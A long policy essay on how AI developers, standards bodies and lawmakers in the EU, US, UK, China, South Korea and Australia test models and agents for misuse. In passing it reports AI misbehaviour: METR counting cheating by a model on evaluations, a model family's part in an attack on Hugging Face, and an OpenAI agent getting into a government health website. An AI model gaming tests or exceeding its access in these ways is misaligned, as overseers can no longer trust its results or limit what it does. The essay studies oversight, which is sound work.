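Critics complain that the companies set their own tests, and Meta's figures for biology are a good example. For a model above its moderate threshold, Meta's illustrative pass mark on one set of dangerous questions is 80% refusals or safe answers. When testers use known attack methods, the pass mark drops to 40%, so a model could pass while giving unsafe answers to as many as 60% of the questions. Meta says it may raise the mark where the risk is higher, but Meta itself will decide when to do so.

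Defenders of the frameworks can reply that the critics know about the 40% only because Meta published it. Once a promise is public, other people can enforce it. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, points out that the frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. California's law requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. Auditors can compare a company's conduct with its framework, and Anthropic commissions an outside review of its procedures about once a year. Investors can ask why a company released a model against its own rules, and might claim that it misled them. At Anthropic, employees can help too, because at least 200 of them see its unredacted risk reports and staff can report violations anonymously.

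This is a good reply for definite promises. If Meta released a model that had reached 75% on the puzzles without running the harder tests, an auditor could prove it had broken its word. It would be much harder to prove Amazon's safeguards were not "appropriate". Meta promises to protect the weights of a critical model only as far as is "commercially practicable". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a critique of Google's latest version, finds its new governance section thin and says it still relies on the company's internal judgement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about the 2025 version, objects that OpenAI doesn't state how sure it must be that its safeguards work, so the document "isn't much of a commitment".

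Enforcement may even make the promises vaguer, because lawyers will recommend vague promises if a company can be punished only for breaking precise ones. Anthropic calls the goals in its safety roadmap public goals, not "hard commitments". Its annual outside review covers whether it followed its procedures, not whether its conclusions were right. It has to get an outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a highly capable model and omits important information, or if the trust that helps oversee the company asks for one. These rules may be sensible for a company that expects to learn as it goes, but they leave an auditor little to enforce.

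Legal requirements can still change which capabilities a company covers. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own framework in 2025, but in May 2026 it published a second document that covers harmful manipulation, explaining how its practices meet new legal requirements in California and Europe (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic also addresses legal requirements in separate documents. Regulators may therefore have more success requiring developers to cover a capability than waiting for them to add it. Even strict enforcement of the published frameworks would make only Meta, among the six companies, test whether its model can launder money, because the others never promised to.

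## Could industry standards and independent verifiers set the tests?

A standard is an agreed, published way of doing something, such as measuring how long a safe resists burglars. Private committees write most standards and can't punish anyone who ignores them, so a standard for misuse tests would depend on other people to enforce it.

Suppose a committee publishes a standard for testing whether payment agents resist fraud. A bank can require the test in its contract with the agent's builder and sue if the builder skips it. An insurer can refuse to cover fraud committed through an untested agent, and a government department can refuse to buy one. After a fraud, a court deciding whether the builder was negligent can treat the standard as evidence of what careful builders do. A legislature can refer to the standard in a statute. The law firm Pillsbury thinks the US government's voluntary work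 on agents may come to influence procurement, companies' checks on their vendors and what supervisors expect of regulated firms.

Following a weak standard isn't a complete defence to a negligence claim. In 1932 a US appeals court held a tugboat company liable for barges lost in a storm, because its tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Most tug owners didn't supply radios either, but the court reasoned that a whole industry can fall short of reasonable care.

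Contracts, insurance and procurement mainly protect the buyer. If a stranger uses an agent to cheat a pensioner, the pensioner has no contract with the agent's developer, and the developer's insurer has little reason to care about the loss unless a court can make the developer pay. Standards that spread through these channels will therefore tend to cover buyers' concerns, such as unreliable or hijacked agents, before they cover misuse against other people.

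### What the existing documents cover

The American work on agents fits this pattern. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* (February 2026) lists as its aims industry-led standards, open-source protocols that let agents work together, and research on agents' security and identity. It names no capability to test. *NIST Requesting Industry Input on Security Risks, Safeguards for Agentic AI* (Collins, 2026) reported that the accompanying request for information dealt with hijacking, backdoors and poisoned data. CAISI, which runs the initiative, also announced listening sessions with health care, education and finance. Its acting director said these were about barriers to adoption, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Agentic AI in Focus Opportunities Risks and Governance* (2026). If a hospital is asked what keeps it from buying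 agents, it will probably mention patients' privacy before forged prescriptions.

Other NIST projects deal more directly with misuse. In May, NIST restarted a group on chemical and biological security within its roughly 280-member AI consortium. Another group in the consortium prepares "zero drafts" of testing standards, which NIST then hands to private standards bodies to finish. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that NIST had not published records of the consortium's meetings or results, so it is hard to tell how much to expect from this work.

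On 24 November NIST published a draft on measuring uplift, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), and it is taking comments until 22 February. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which the US government has adopted in place of "artificial intelligence" (Terrill, 2026, *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*). Uplift is central to misuse, so this draft matters more for the subject than the whole agent initiative does. Like NIST's earlier guidance on misuse, it is not yet final.

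Outside the US government, the main documents are these:

| Document | What it sets out | Does it name misuse capabilities to test? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), an international standard | How an organisation should manage AI: policies, responsibilities, risk assessments, internal audits | No |
| European standards for the AI Act (originally due in April 2025) | Risk management, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and quality management for high-risk systems | No; the topics follow the Act's general requirements |
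| OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications (December 2025), from a software security non-profit | Ten weaknesses, such as hijacked goals, misused tools and poisoned memory | It names attacks to try on an agent, but not crimes to try with one |
| Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI (January 2026) | Limits on what agents may do, people who answer for them, technical controls, guidance for users | No; it advises testing agents before deployment |
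| Frontier Model Forum papers | The kinds of test that large developers run, mainly for biology and hacking | Yes, in broad terms, without common pass marks |

The European standards will be the most binding, because the AI Act presumes that a company following them meets the matching legal requirements. But they cover only high-risk systems, which leaves out many agents that a thief could use. The Forum's papers are the closest to a list of capabilities, though its members are the companies that would have to run the tests.

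The second edition of the Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) sets out ten principles for managing the risks of agents, including least privilege (giving an agent no more access than its job needs), resilience to attack and the ability to interrupt the agent. It reports that some principles are well established, with tools that make shared standards easier. Work on groups of agents and on agents' supply chains is still at the research stage.

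### A test of safes and an audit of implants

Underwriters Laboratories, an American testing body founded with insurers' backing in 1894, rates safes by attacking them. To earn a TL-15 rating, a safe must keep out skilled testers for 15 minutes while they use common hand tools and portable power tools, counting only the time they spend working on it. TL-30 doubles the time and adds tools such as power saws and cutting wheels. Insurers use these ratings when deciding how much to cover.

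The ratings are useful because they state the tools, the time and the pass mark, without claiming that a safe is secure against everybody. A rating for a payments agent could similarly state that three fraud specialists using a named model spent 40 hours trying to get it to pay a thief and never succeeded. That rating would have to expire much sooner, though, because a burglar has to drill each safe separately, while a trick that gets past an agent's safeguards may work on every copy and can be shared with other attackers.

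The French breast implant maker Poly Implant Prothèse shows how a check of procedures can fail. The company used cheap industrial silicone not approved for implants. TÜV Rheinland, a German certification firm, had approved the company's quality system and visited eight times between 1998 and 2008, but it announced every visit in advance and never inspected the business records or had the implants examined. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after hundreds of thousands of women had received the company's implants. The EU's highest court later held that the rules at the time gave certifiers no general duty to examine the product.

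An audit of procedures can still catch an honest company's mistakes, and most AI companies aren't committing the kind of fraud the implant maker did. But a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, like the one TÜV Rheinland issued, is evidence about a company's procedures. It can show that the company has a process for assessing risks, but not whether its agent can launder money, because the auditor doesn't have to check.

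### California's private verifiers

On 9 September 2026, California's governor signed two laws on private checks of AI. The first, SB 813, gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to decide who can become an "independent verification organisation". According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical expertise, manages its conflicts of interest and is independent of the companies it assesses. A verifier may charge those companies market rates, but its fee can't depend on the result.

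Applicants also propose their own benchmarks and methods, and the law doesn't list any capability that these must cover. An early version of the bill required applicants to explain how they would deal with cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, malign persuasion, and models that act autonomously or escape, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). A later version, described by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, would have had a state commission write minimum and advanced standards, but the legislature dropped both provisions.

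A developer gains little by hiring a verifier. California, unlike Illinois, does not require anyone to have an audit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Under an early version of the bill, a court would have presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, and the injured person would have had to prove otherwise. Dropping that presumption removed the best reason to pay for a good test, but it was sensible while nobody agrees on the tests, because a developer could have used a weak one to defend itself against people its system had harmed.

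The second law, AB 1405, sets up a public register of AI auditors by 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may sell a "covered" audit, which checks the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. This definition has the same problem as the implants, because an auditor can check controls without testing what the agent can do. An audit of a large developer might well check whether the developer followed its own safety framework, and few frameworks include any commitments about crimes such as money laundering.

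The rules on the audit report are better. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor must describe what it didn't assess and any important gaps in its access to the system. Readers need this information to judge how far to rely on a pass. The rules on independence are mixed. Auditors can't assess their own work, and an individual can't negotiate for a job with the company during the audit. An earlier version also barred auditors from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards, but the signed law doesn't.

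A verifier's report goes to the company that paid for it. Verifiers must send the state an annual summary of their methods, but not of their results, so a developer could try several verifiers and mention only the one that passed its agent. Suppose three verifiers each catch 90% of dangerous agents and make mistakes independently. A dangerous agent tested by all three has a 27% chance of getting at least one pass. If each catches only 40%, the chance is 94%. The agency could prevent this by making verifiers register every assessment before it starts and report how it ended.

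The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 as premature. According to Citizen Portal's account of a hearing, its witness warned that a register without objective standards would lead to audits of questionable quality and create distrust. Her concern was reasonable, because the signed law requires auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available", and for most kinds of misuse none are. But waiting for standards can slow their development, since auditors learn what a standard should contain by doing audits. The register at least requires auditors to disclose which standards they use and what supports their claims of accuracy.

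Money may be a harder problem. METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face used about $400,000 worth of computation, which OpenAI provided free, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. The investigators also relied on a model from the same family as the one that took part in the attack. Few small verifiers could afford that much computation unless the company under investigation donated it. SB 813's rules on fees don't mention free computation, and the agency should decide whether it counts as payment.

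Registration could add to the cost. The agency estimated that an earlier version of AB 1405 would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). If 50 auditors had to cover even the lower figure through fees, each would pay $100,000 a year. A large accountancy firm could easily pay that, but a group of six specialists in payment fraud might drop out.

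### Do standards improve on companies' own tests?

The best argument for a standard is that it would make results comparable. Testers can reach very different scores for equally capable models if they allow different numbers of attempts at each puzzle or, as METR found with GPT-5.6 Sol, count cheating differently. A standard could settle these choices, and verifiers could then repeat each other's work.

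Standards can also be quicker to revise than statutes if a technical body can publish a new version whenever it likes, but they lose some of that advantage when committees need broad agreement. The European committees missed their deadline, and NIST's comment period on uplift lasts 90 days. UK AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI can complete doubles every 4.7 months, so the comment period alone takes almost two thirds of that time. A standard should therefore specify only the parts of a test that go out of date slowly, such as how to count attempts.

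Companies with money can send engineers to every committee meeting, while fraud victims rarely send anyone. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that industry's part in writing standards could dilute the constraints on agents. This might happen without bad faith under SB 813, whose working groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies but need not include a bank's fraud investigator or anybody who has helped a stalking victim. The groups could easily overlook fraud and stalking as a result.

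Another complaint is that people often have to buy standards to read them. In 2024 the EU's highest court ruled that the public was entitled to see European standards on toy safety, because they form part of EU law. Misuse tests can't be entirely public, since a criminal could study them. It would be sensible to publish the method, the pass mark and the results, but keep the individual tasks and known ways past the safeguards confidential.

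### What is ready for a standard

Industry standards could already cover how testers report results. Every report could state the model version, the scaffold, the number of attempts, the computing budget, how the testers counted refusals and cheating, and how often people disagreed with an AI judge. People can agree to disclose these details without first agreeing on how dangerous an agent is. Standards could also already cover how to contain dangerous tests, because the incidents of 2026 showed what such rules need to include. Bengio and colleagues say that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that companies lack incentives to adopt them.

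Some safeguard tests of finished service agents are also nearly ready, because a company's records show whether a tester got the agent to pay a stranger or hand over a customer's phone number. A committee could set the testers' time and tools, as is done for safes, and each sector could choose its own pass mark.

Any pass mark for uplift in biology would be largely a guess today, because the largest trial with novices was inconclusive, and Bengio and colleagues still list uplift studies and practical thresholds among the priorities for research. A standard could already specify how to run an uplift trial, including who counts as a novice and which tools the control group gets.

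Tests of how agents coordinate, launder money or follow a person over time are further off, because nobody seems to have published a good one. Brookings' *Agentic AI Evaluation* says that evaluations of agents in general still lack agreed standards of scientific validity. Adopting a poor test early could be worse than having none, since companies would design their agents to pass it and cite the certificate in court. Until a working test exists, a certificate for an agent that moves money should state that nobody has tested whether the agent can launder money.

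## What does the law require, and should it require more?

Developers can ignore industry standards, but they have to follow the statutes of any country where they want to do business. As of December 2026, most statutes on advanced AI require developers to describe how they manage dangers, but hardly any require them to test for any particular danger.

### The European Union

Article 55 of the AI Act comes closest to requiring tests for misusable capabilities, though it doesn't name any. It applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that a model has such risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, attack it to find its weaknesses, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

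The Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show how they comply, does name some. Signatories must always assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, including whether the model makes an attack easier or more damaging;
- cyber offence, meaning large and sophisticated attacks, for example through automated discovery of software flaws;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions;
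- loss of control over the model.

A developer can refuse to sign, as Meta did in 2025, but it then has to show in some other way that it meets Article 55.

The Code also sets good rules for how to test. Testers must try as hard to bring out a model's abilities as a realistic misuser would, and must give it a scaffold and tools like those it will have in use. A signatory that sold an agent but tested the model only as a chatbot would break this commitment. Qualified outsiders must test the model too, unless it is at least as safe as one the company has already fully assessed, or the company searched early and found nobody suitable. A public call for evaluators that stays open for 20 working days could count as such a search. Good evaluators are scarce, so companies may rely on the second exception often.

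Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines. The maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to *AI Evaluations Go Mandatory as Models Game Tests* (Mills, 2026). A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can also run its own tests, demand access to the model, and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. But a developer doesn't need anyone's approval before release.

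Gardhouse and colleagues find that the Code requires far more to prevent misuse than the Act does, but its four risks do not include money laundering, false accounts or the tracking of individuals. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, but each first judges for itself whether mass fraud is one. Article 55 binds only the model's developer, not the companies that build or deploy agents.

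### The United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model and earn more than $500 million a year. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.005% of revenue for a developer that earns $20 billion.

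The law defines the catastrophes a framework must address, but the company chooses the thresholds and the tests. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach from 1 January 2027. It gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, rather than California's usual 15 days, and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations. Illinois's SB 315 adds independent third-party audits, which IAPP's *A View from DC* calls its main distinguishing feature.

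The federal government invites companies to take part in tests, and a company that declines faces no penalty. Following President Trump's executive order of 2 June, the White House met its August deadline to complete a framework for testing whether advanced models can be used to hack (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). Developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance (MeriTalk, *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*).

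The arrangement may also lack independence. Mills cites an Associated Press report that staff at the government's testing centre, formerly CAISI, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. If so, companies and the public might reasonably wonder whether the centre would test a company more harshly or more leniently depending on its standing with the White House.

In the September accord, six companies promised the White House that they would have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee responsible for AI. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

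### Britain, China, South Korea and Australia

No British law requires developers to test advanced models. UK AISI tests many of them, but only with the developers' agreement. The government's September 2026 update on AI listed no bill on the subject.

Chinese law requires tests, but mostly of a model's output. Under rules from 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. Regulators can order a company to correct or suspend its service. A national standard that supports these rules calls for a set of questions the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them to pass. The standard's categories are mainly about forbidden political content, discrimination, and violations of commercial and personal rights. A model could pass without anyone checking whether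 it can break into a network when it has tools. A model that passes could also still answer a user who simply repeats a refused request.

South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since 22 January 2026. A company whose system took more than 10²⁶ operations to train must identify, assess and reduce the system's risks and report the results to the science ministry. The Act doesn't specify which capabilities to assess. The highest fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), which is less than it would cost to hire one good tester for a few months. The government also promised to impose no fines for at least the first year.

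Australia announced plans for mandatory rules on 10 November, after an OpenAI agent got into a government health website. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), developers of the most advanced models would have to manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, publish safety frameworks and report incidents quickly. A new regulator would enforce the rules with "significant penalties". There is no draft law yet, and the government hasn't said which models the rules would cover or how large the penalties would be. In July the Prime Minister said in *AI in Australia's interests* that the government expected to legislate its AI standards early in 2027.

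The government also accepted a recommendation to consider a "failure to prevent" offence. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, it would apply when a model engages in harmful conduct and its developer hasn't taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. It could encourage testing even without a list of capabilities that must be tested, because a company that had never tested would struggle to show that it took reasonable steps. It is unclear whether "harmful conduct" would include a fraud that the model's user ordered.

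| Jurisdiction | Duty to test named capabilities | Duty to publish a framework |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Yes for signatories of the Code, which names four risks; other developers must test, but the law gives them no list | Signatories send a framework to the Commission's AI Office and publish a summary where this helps to reduce risk |
| California | No; the law defines catastrophes, and companies choose the tests | Yes |
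| New York (from January 2027) and Illinois | No; similar approach to California's, with audits in Illinois | Yes |
| United States, federal | No; voluntary cyber tests | No |
| United Kingdom | No; voluntary tests by UK AISI | No |
| China | No; the required tests mostly cover content | No |
| South Korea | No; a general duty to assess risks | No; companies report to the ministry |
| Australia (proposed) | Not yet specified; companies would have to allow independent evaluation | Yes |

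### Anthropic's plan

In June, Anthropic (2026) published a plan for laws on advanced AI, written mainly for the US government. At the same time, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that it was "time to go beyond transparency" and compared AI with aircraft and medicines, as Financial Express reported.

The plan would require developers to test for four dangers: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up or amplify the other three. Within six months of the law's passage, each developer would also have to start engaging at least one independent evaluator. The evaluator would get access to the strongest models and the unredacted reports, and then publish its own assessment of the danger. It could run further tests but wouldn't have to, so Financial Express slightly overstates the requirement when it describes it as mandatory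 testing by third parties.

Anthropic says there should be a way to block or deter the release of models that pose significant catastrophic risks, and offers legislators a set of options for this. An agency could act in any of four situations:

- the developer hasn't completed and published the required reports or evaluations;
- the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest;
- the evaluator had too little time or access;
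- the developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe even with safeguards.

The agency could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrects the problem, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. To prevent abuse, legislators could require the agency to go to court for these measures, or forbid it to act on its own assessment of the danger.

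That last restriction could delay the response to a known danger. Suppose an intelligence agency learns that a criminal group has a way to make a model far better at hacking, and neither the developer nor the evaluator knows about it. The regulator would have to wait until one of them changed its assessment. But a regulator free to act on its own assessment could block a company's model for political reasons. A better compromise would let the regulator order a new evaluation when it has new evidence, and block the model if that evaluation confirms the danger.

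The plan handles the choice of evaluator better than California's law on private verifiers. Anthropic suggests that the government rate evaluators and randomly assign the good ones to developers, at least in high-stakes cases. That would stop developers from choosing a lenient evaluator.

The plan would exempt small firms. It covers a developer only if it trains models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. If an independent evaluation cost $5 million a year, that would be less than 1% of AI revenue for a firm over the first threshold, or less than 0.5% of AI research and development spending for a firm over the second. The plan therefore largely avoids the usual objection that testing duties overburden start-ups. But it would also exempt a small firm that turned a downloaded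 model into an excellent tool for fraud.

The list has only four areas. It leaves out manipulation, which the European Code covers, and chemical weapons, which both the Code and Anthropic's own safety policy cover. A company that proposes a legal list has an interest in keeping it close to what it already tests, so legislators should treat the four areas as a starting point.

### Bills in Congress

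The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, is the closest thing in Congress to a mandatory government test for misuse. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to each covered model before its release and again after substantial modifications. The NSA would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to examine whether the model could enable serious cyber threats or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. MeriTalk reports that developers would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations to release a model, but could release it anyway if the government missed its deadline.

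This deadline protects developers from indefinite delay, but it makes public safety depend on the NSA's staffing. Suppose developers submit 60 models and major updates a year, and the NSA has three teams that each need 30 days per review. The teams can finish about 36, and the other 24 can go on sale without a completed review. One of the bill's sponsors, Josh Gottheimer, argues that private testers can't fill the gap because they lack the capacity and security clearances. A better rule would let the NSA review the most capable models first and extend the deadline only for those.

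Secrecy can also keep test results from people who need them. The NSA can safely hold a result that would help a criminal, but it may not share that result with a waterworks that has to decide whether to take an old controller offline. The law should require the agency to warn the organisations at risk, even if the warning leaves out how the attack works. Redactions in developers' public reports raise the same problem. Under Anthropic's plan, the evaluator reads the full report and says publicly whether the developer had good reason to remove each important passage, so the public can know whether the developer cut dangerous details or something embarrassing.

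The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would set up a different system. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), large developers would have to publish and follow a framework and have an independent audit every year. Those with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending above $10 billion over three years would also need a licensed verifier to continuously assess whether their safeguards were good enough. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day. If a model presented an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend it, initially for up to 45 days.

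The bill's definitions would exclude much of the misuse that agents make possible. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The thousand fraudsters imagined earlier take $8.6 billion together, but no single incident would reach $1 billion.

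Theft and cyberattacks also count only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight or intervention". An agent could therefore fall outside this part of the definition if a criminal supervises it. Helping with a "cyber weapon" that isn't publicly available would still count, but the bill doesn't define the term. A law against misuse should cover what people can do with an agent whether or not they supervise it.

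The coverage threshold could also become a problem. The bill applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it lets officials raise that number but not lower it. If better methods halved the computing power needed for a given ability each year, a dangerous model that takes 4 × 10²⁶ operations to train today would take only 10²⁶ in two years, and the bill would not cover new models like it. Anthropic anticipates this in its plan and suggests adding a threshold based on what models can do.

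Other bills deal with what happens after something goes wrong. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. The Act would not require testing, but its sponsor, Ted Lieu, is also drafting a testing bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

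None of these bills is likely to pass unchanged. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to let states keep stricter laws, and that her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes. Democrats will control both houses from January, but a Republican president can veto what they pass. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), sees openings for legislation but calls its scope and timing uncertain.

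Industry groups would rather have one national set of AI rules. The trade association CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects from faster adoption of AI, and that the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions. Even if the figure were right, it would be an argument against having fifty different tests, with little bearing on whether developers should have to pass a single one.

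### Statutory testing in Britain

Britain has a capable public tester with no legal power, whereas most countries have the opposite problem. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called in September for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator.

A statute could give UK AISI the right to test a model before its release in Britain, choose the tests itself and publish the results. The main argument against this is that developers now cooperate willingly, and might share less with an institute that could punish them. This worry is serious because UK AISI needs to talk to a developer's engineers as well as have access to the model. Parliament could reduce the risk by leaving the testing to UK AISI and giving a separate regulator the power to fine a developer or block a release. Australia plans a similar division between its AI Safety Institute and a new regulator.

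### Should the law contain the list?

A law can name the capabilities that every developer must test for, or it can leave the choice to developers and check what they do. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, is the best-known defence of the second approach. It describes an "evidence dilemma": if legislators act too early, they may entrench rules that don't work, and if they wait, society may suffer harm that a rule could have prevented. SB 53 deals with this by relying on developers, who have most of the expertise, to design their own methods and disclose their evidence. Government bodies then verify the developers' claims.

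Ziosi and colleagues call SB 53 a first step and say that California needs stronger evaluation and better incident reports. Some contributors have since taken jobs with an interest in the outcome, though this doesn't weaken their arguments. One is now at the California office that receives those reports, one is at Anthropic, and one of the advisers is at OpenAI.

Their argument is convincing for test methods. The FRONTIER Act gives officials 180 days to write its first rules, and UK AISI estimates that the length of hacking tasks models can complete doubles in less time than that.

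But the capabilities change much more slowly than the tests. The European Code named cyber offence in July 2025, and nobody would remove it now. A legislature could name the capability and leave the test to a technical body, as with the simulated networks. Pass marks and particular tests go out of date within months, which is a good reason to keep them out of a statute, but that reason doesn't apply to the names of the harms.

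Naming a harm can also change what companies do, as it did with OpenAI and manipulation. No law on advanced models names money laundering, and most developers have never promised to test for it. An official can therefore verify that these developers kept their promises without learning whether their models can help launder money.

Verification also needs more skilled staff than its defenders may expect. If five developers each design their own tests for six capabilities, an inspector has to understand 30 methods, compared with six if the developers share one method for each capability. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that governments already struggle to pay for the expertise needed to supervise agents. Information Age reports that the head of Australia's professional body for technology workers asked where the people who would do the testing were in the plan.

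A list of dangers to test for can do harm if a company moves its best testers to those dangers and stops looking for others, so the list needs an open-ended search alongside it, as in the European Code. Trust in developers is most useful in that search, because they see new abilities first.

### One law for general models, or rules for each sector?

A law like Article 55 applies to a model whatever people use it for. The alternative is to let financial, energy and health regulators each write rules for agents in their own sector. Neither approach would be enough alone, as two examples of agents show.

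Suppose a developer releases a general agent that can take over a hardened company network in fifteen hours for under $200. Under sector rules alone, the energy regulator makes power companies test their defences against it, and the financial regulator does the same for banks. Neither can order the developer to test the agent before release, because the developer is neither a power company nor a bank. Criminals may already have the agent by the time the regulators learn how capable it is. Criminals can also target organisations subject to the weakest rules, such as law firms, builders' merchants and small charities, which may have no regulator that considers hacking.

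Ten regulators might also demand ten versions of the same test. A general law can require one good test before release and require that all ten receive the result. But that test can't show whether the agent could poison a particular town's water, since that depends on the town's equipment, its alarms and who is on duty.

Suppose a twelve-person firm adapts a small open-weight model to trade shares. A general law would probably not cover it, because the firm is far too small and the model took too little computing power to train. Market manipulation isn't among the European Code's four risks or Anthropic's. The FRONTIER Act also excludes lost share value from its definition of property damage, so if the agent spread a false story that cut the value of a bank's shares by $5 billion, that loss would not count as property damage.

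A financial regulator is much better placed because it can see the firm's orders, knows what spoofing looks like, and can make the firm test its order checks before the agent trades. A firm of twelve people could fairly worry about paying for the tests without a large developer's budget. The regulator could provide a simulated market and charge by the volume of trade the firm wants to automate, so a firm that makes a few hundred small trades a day would pay little.

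But the financial regulator would miss dangers that come from the model. Forty firms might each pass a test alone and still react to the same false report at the same moment, because their agents all run on one developer's model. Only the developer or someone else who could see all forty firms would notice. The regulator also has no power over an amateur abroad who manipulates prices with a general agent, unless a broker it supervises handles the orders.

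Open-weight models make both kinds of law harder to enforce. A general law can do little once a developer has published the weights, and a developer in another country may ignore the law. A bill in Congress would ban Chinese open-weight models from US government devices. This might protect government data, but it wouldn't stop a criminal from downloading the same model. For these models, the sector rules matter more, because a bank can test its defences against a model even if its developer never tested it. The bank's regulator should say which downloadable models the bank has to use as attackers, and update the list whenever a much stronger one appears.

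Existing proposals leave room for both. The FRONTIER Act would preserve rules for deployers and users, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, and the Australian government wants existing regulators to handle AI risks in their sectors while it deals separately with the most advanced systems. However, the law firm Maddocks describes the two tiers as everyday harms, such as automated decisions, and novel ones, such as systems that pursue goals nobody intended. Mass fraud by a gang using an obedient general agent doesn't fit neatly into either tier. Unless the law assigns responsibility for such fraud, each regulator may leave it to the other.

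Shared responsibility can also be slow. In Europe, national authorities supervise many AI products, while the AI Office supervises the models inside them. Gardhouse and colleagues find that agents complicate this division and may delay intervention. If a service agent starts giving customers' phone numbers to thieves, the national authority may blame the model and the AI Office may blame the tools the builder added. Some authority needs the power to restrict the agent before the cause is known, and the one nearest to the victims can usually act first.
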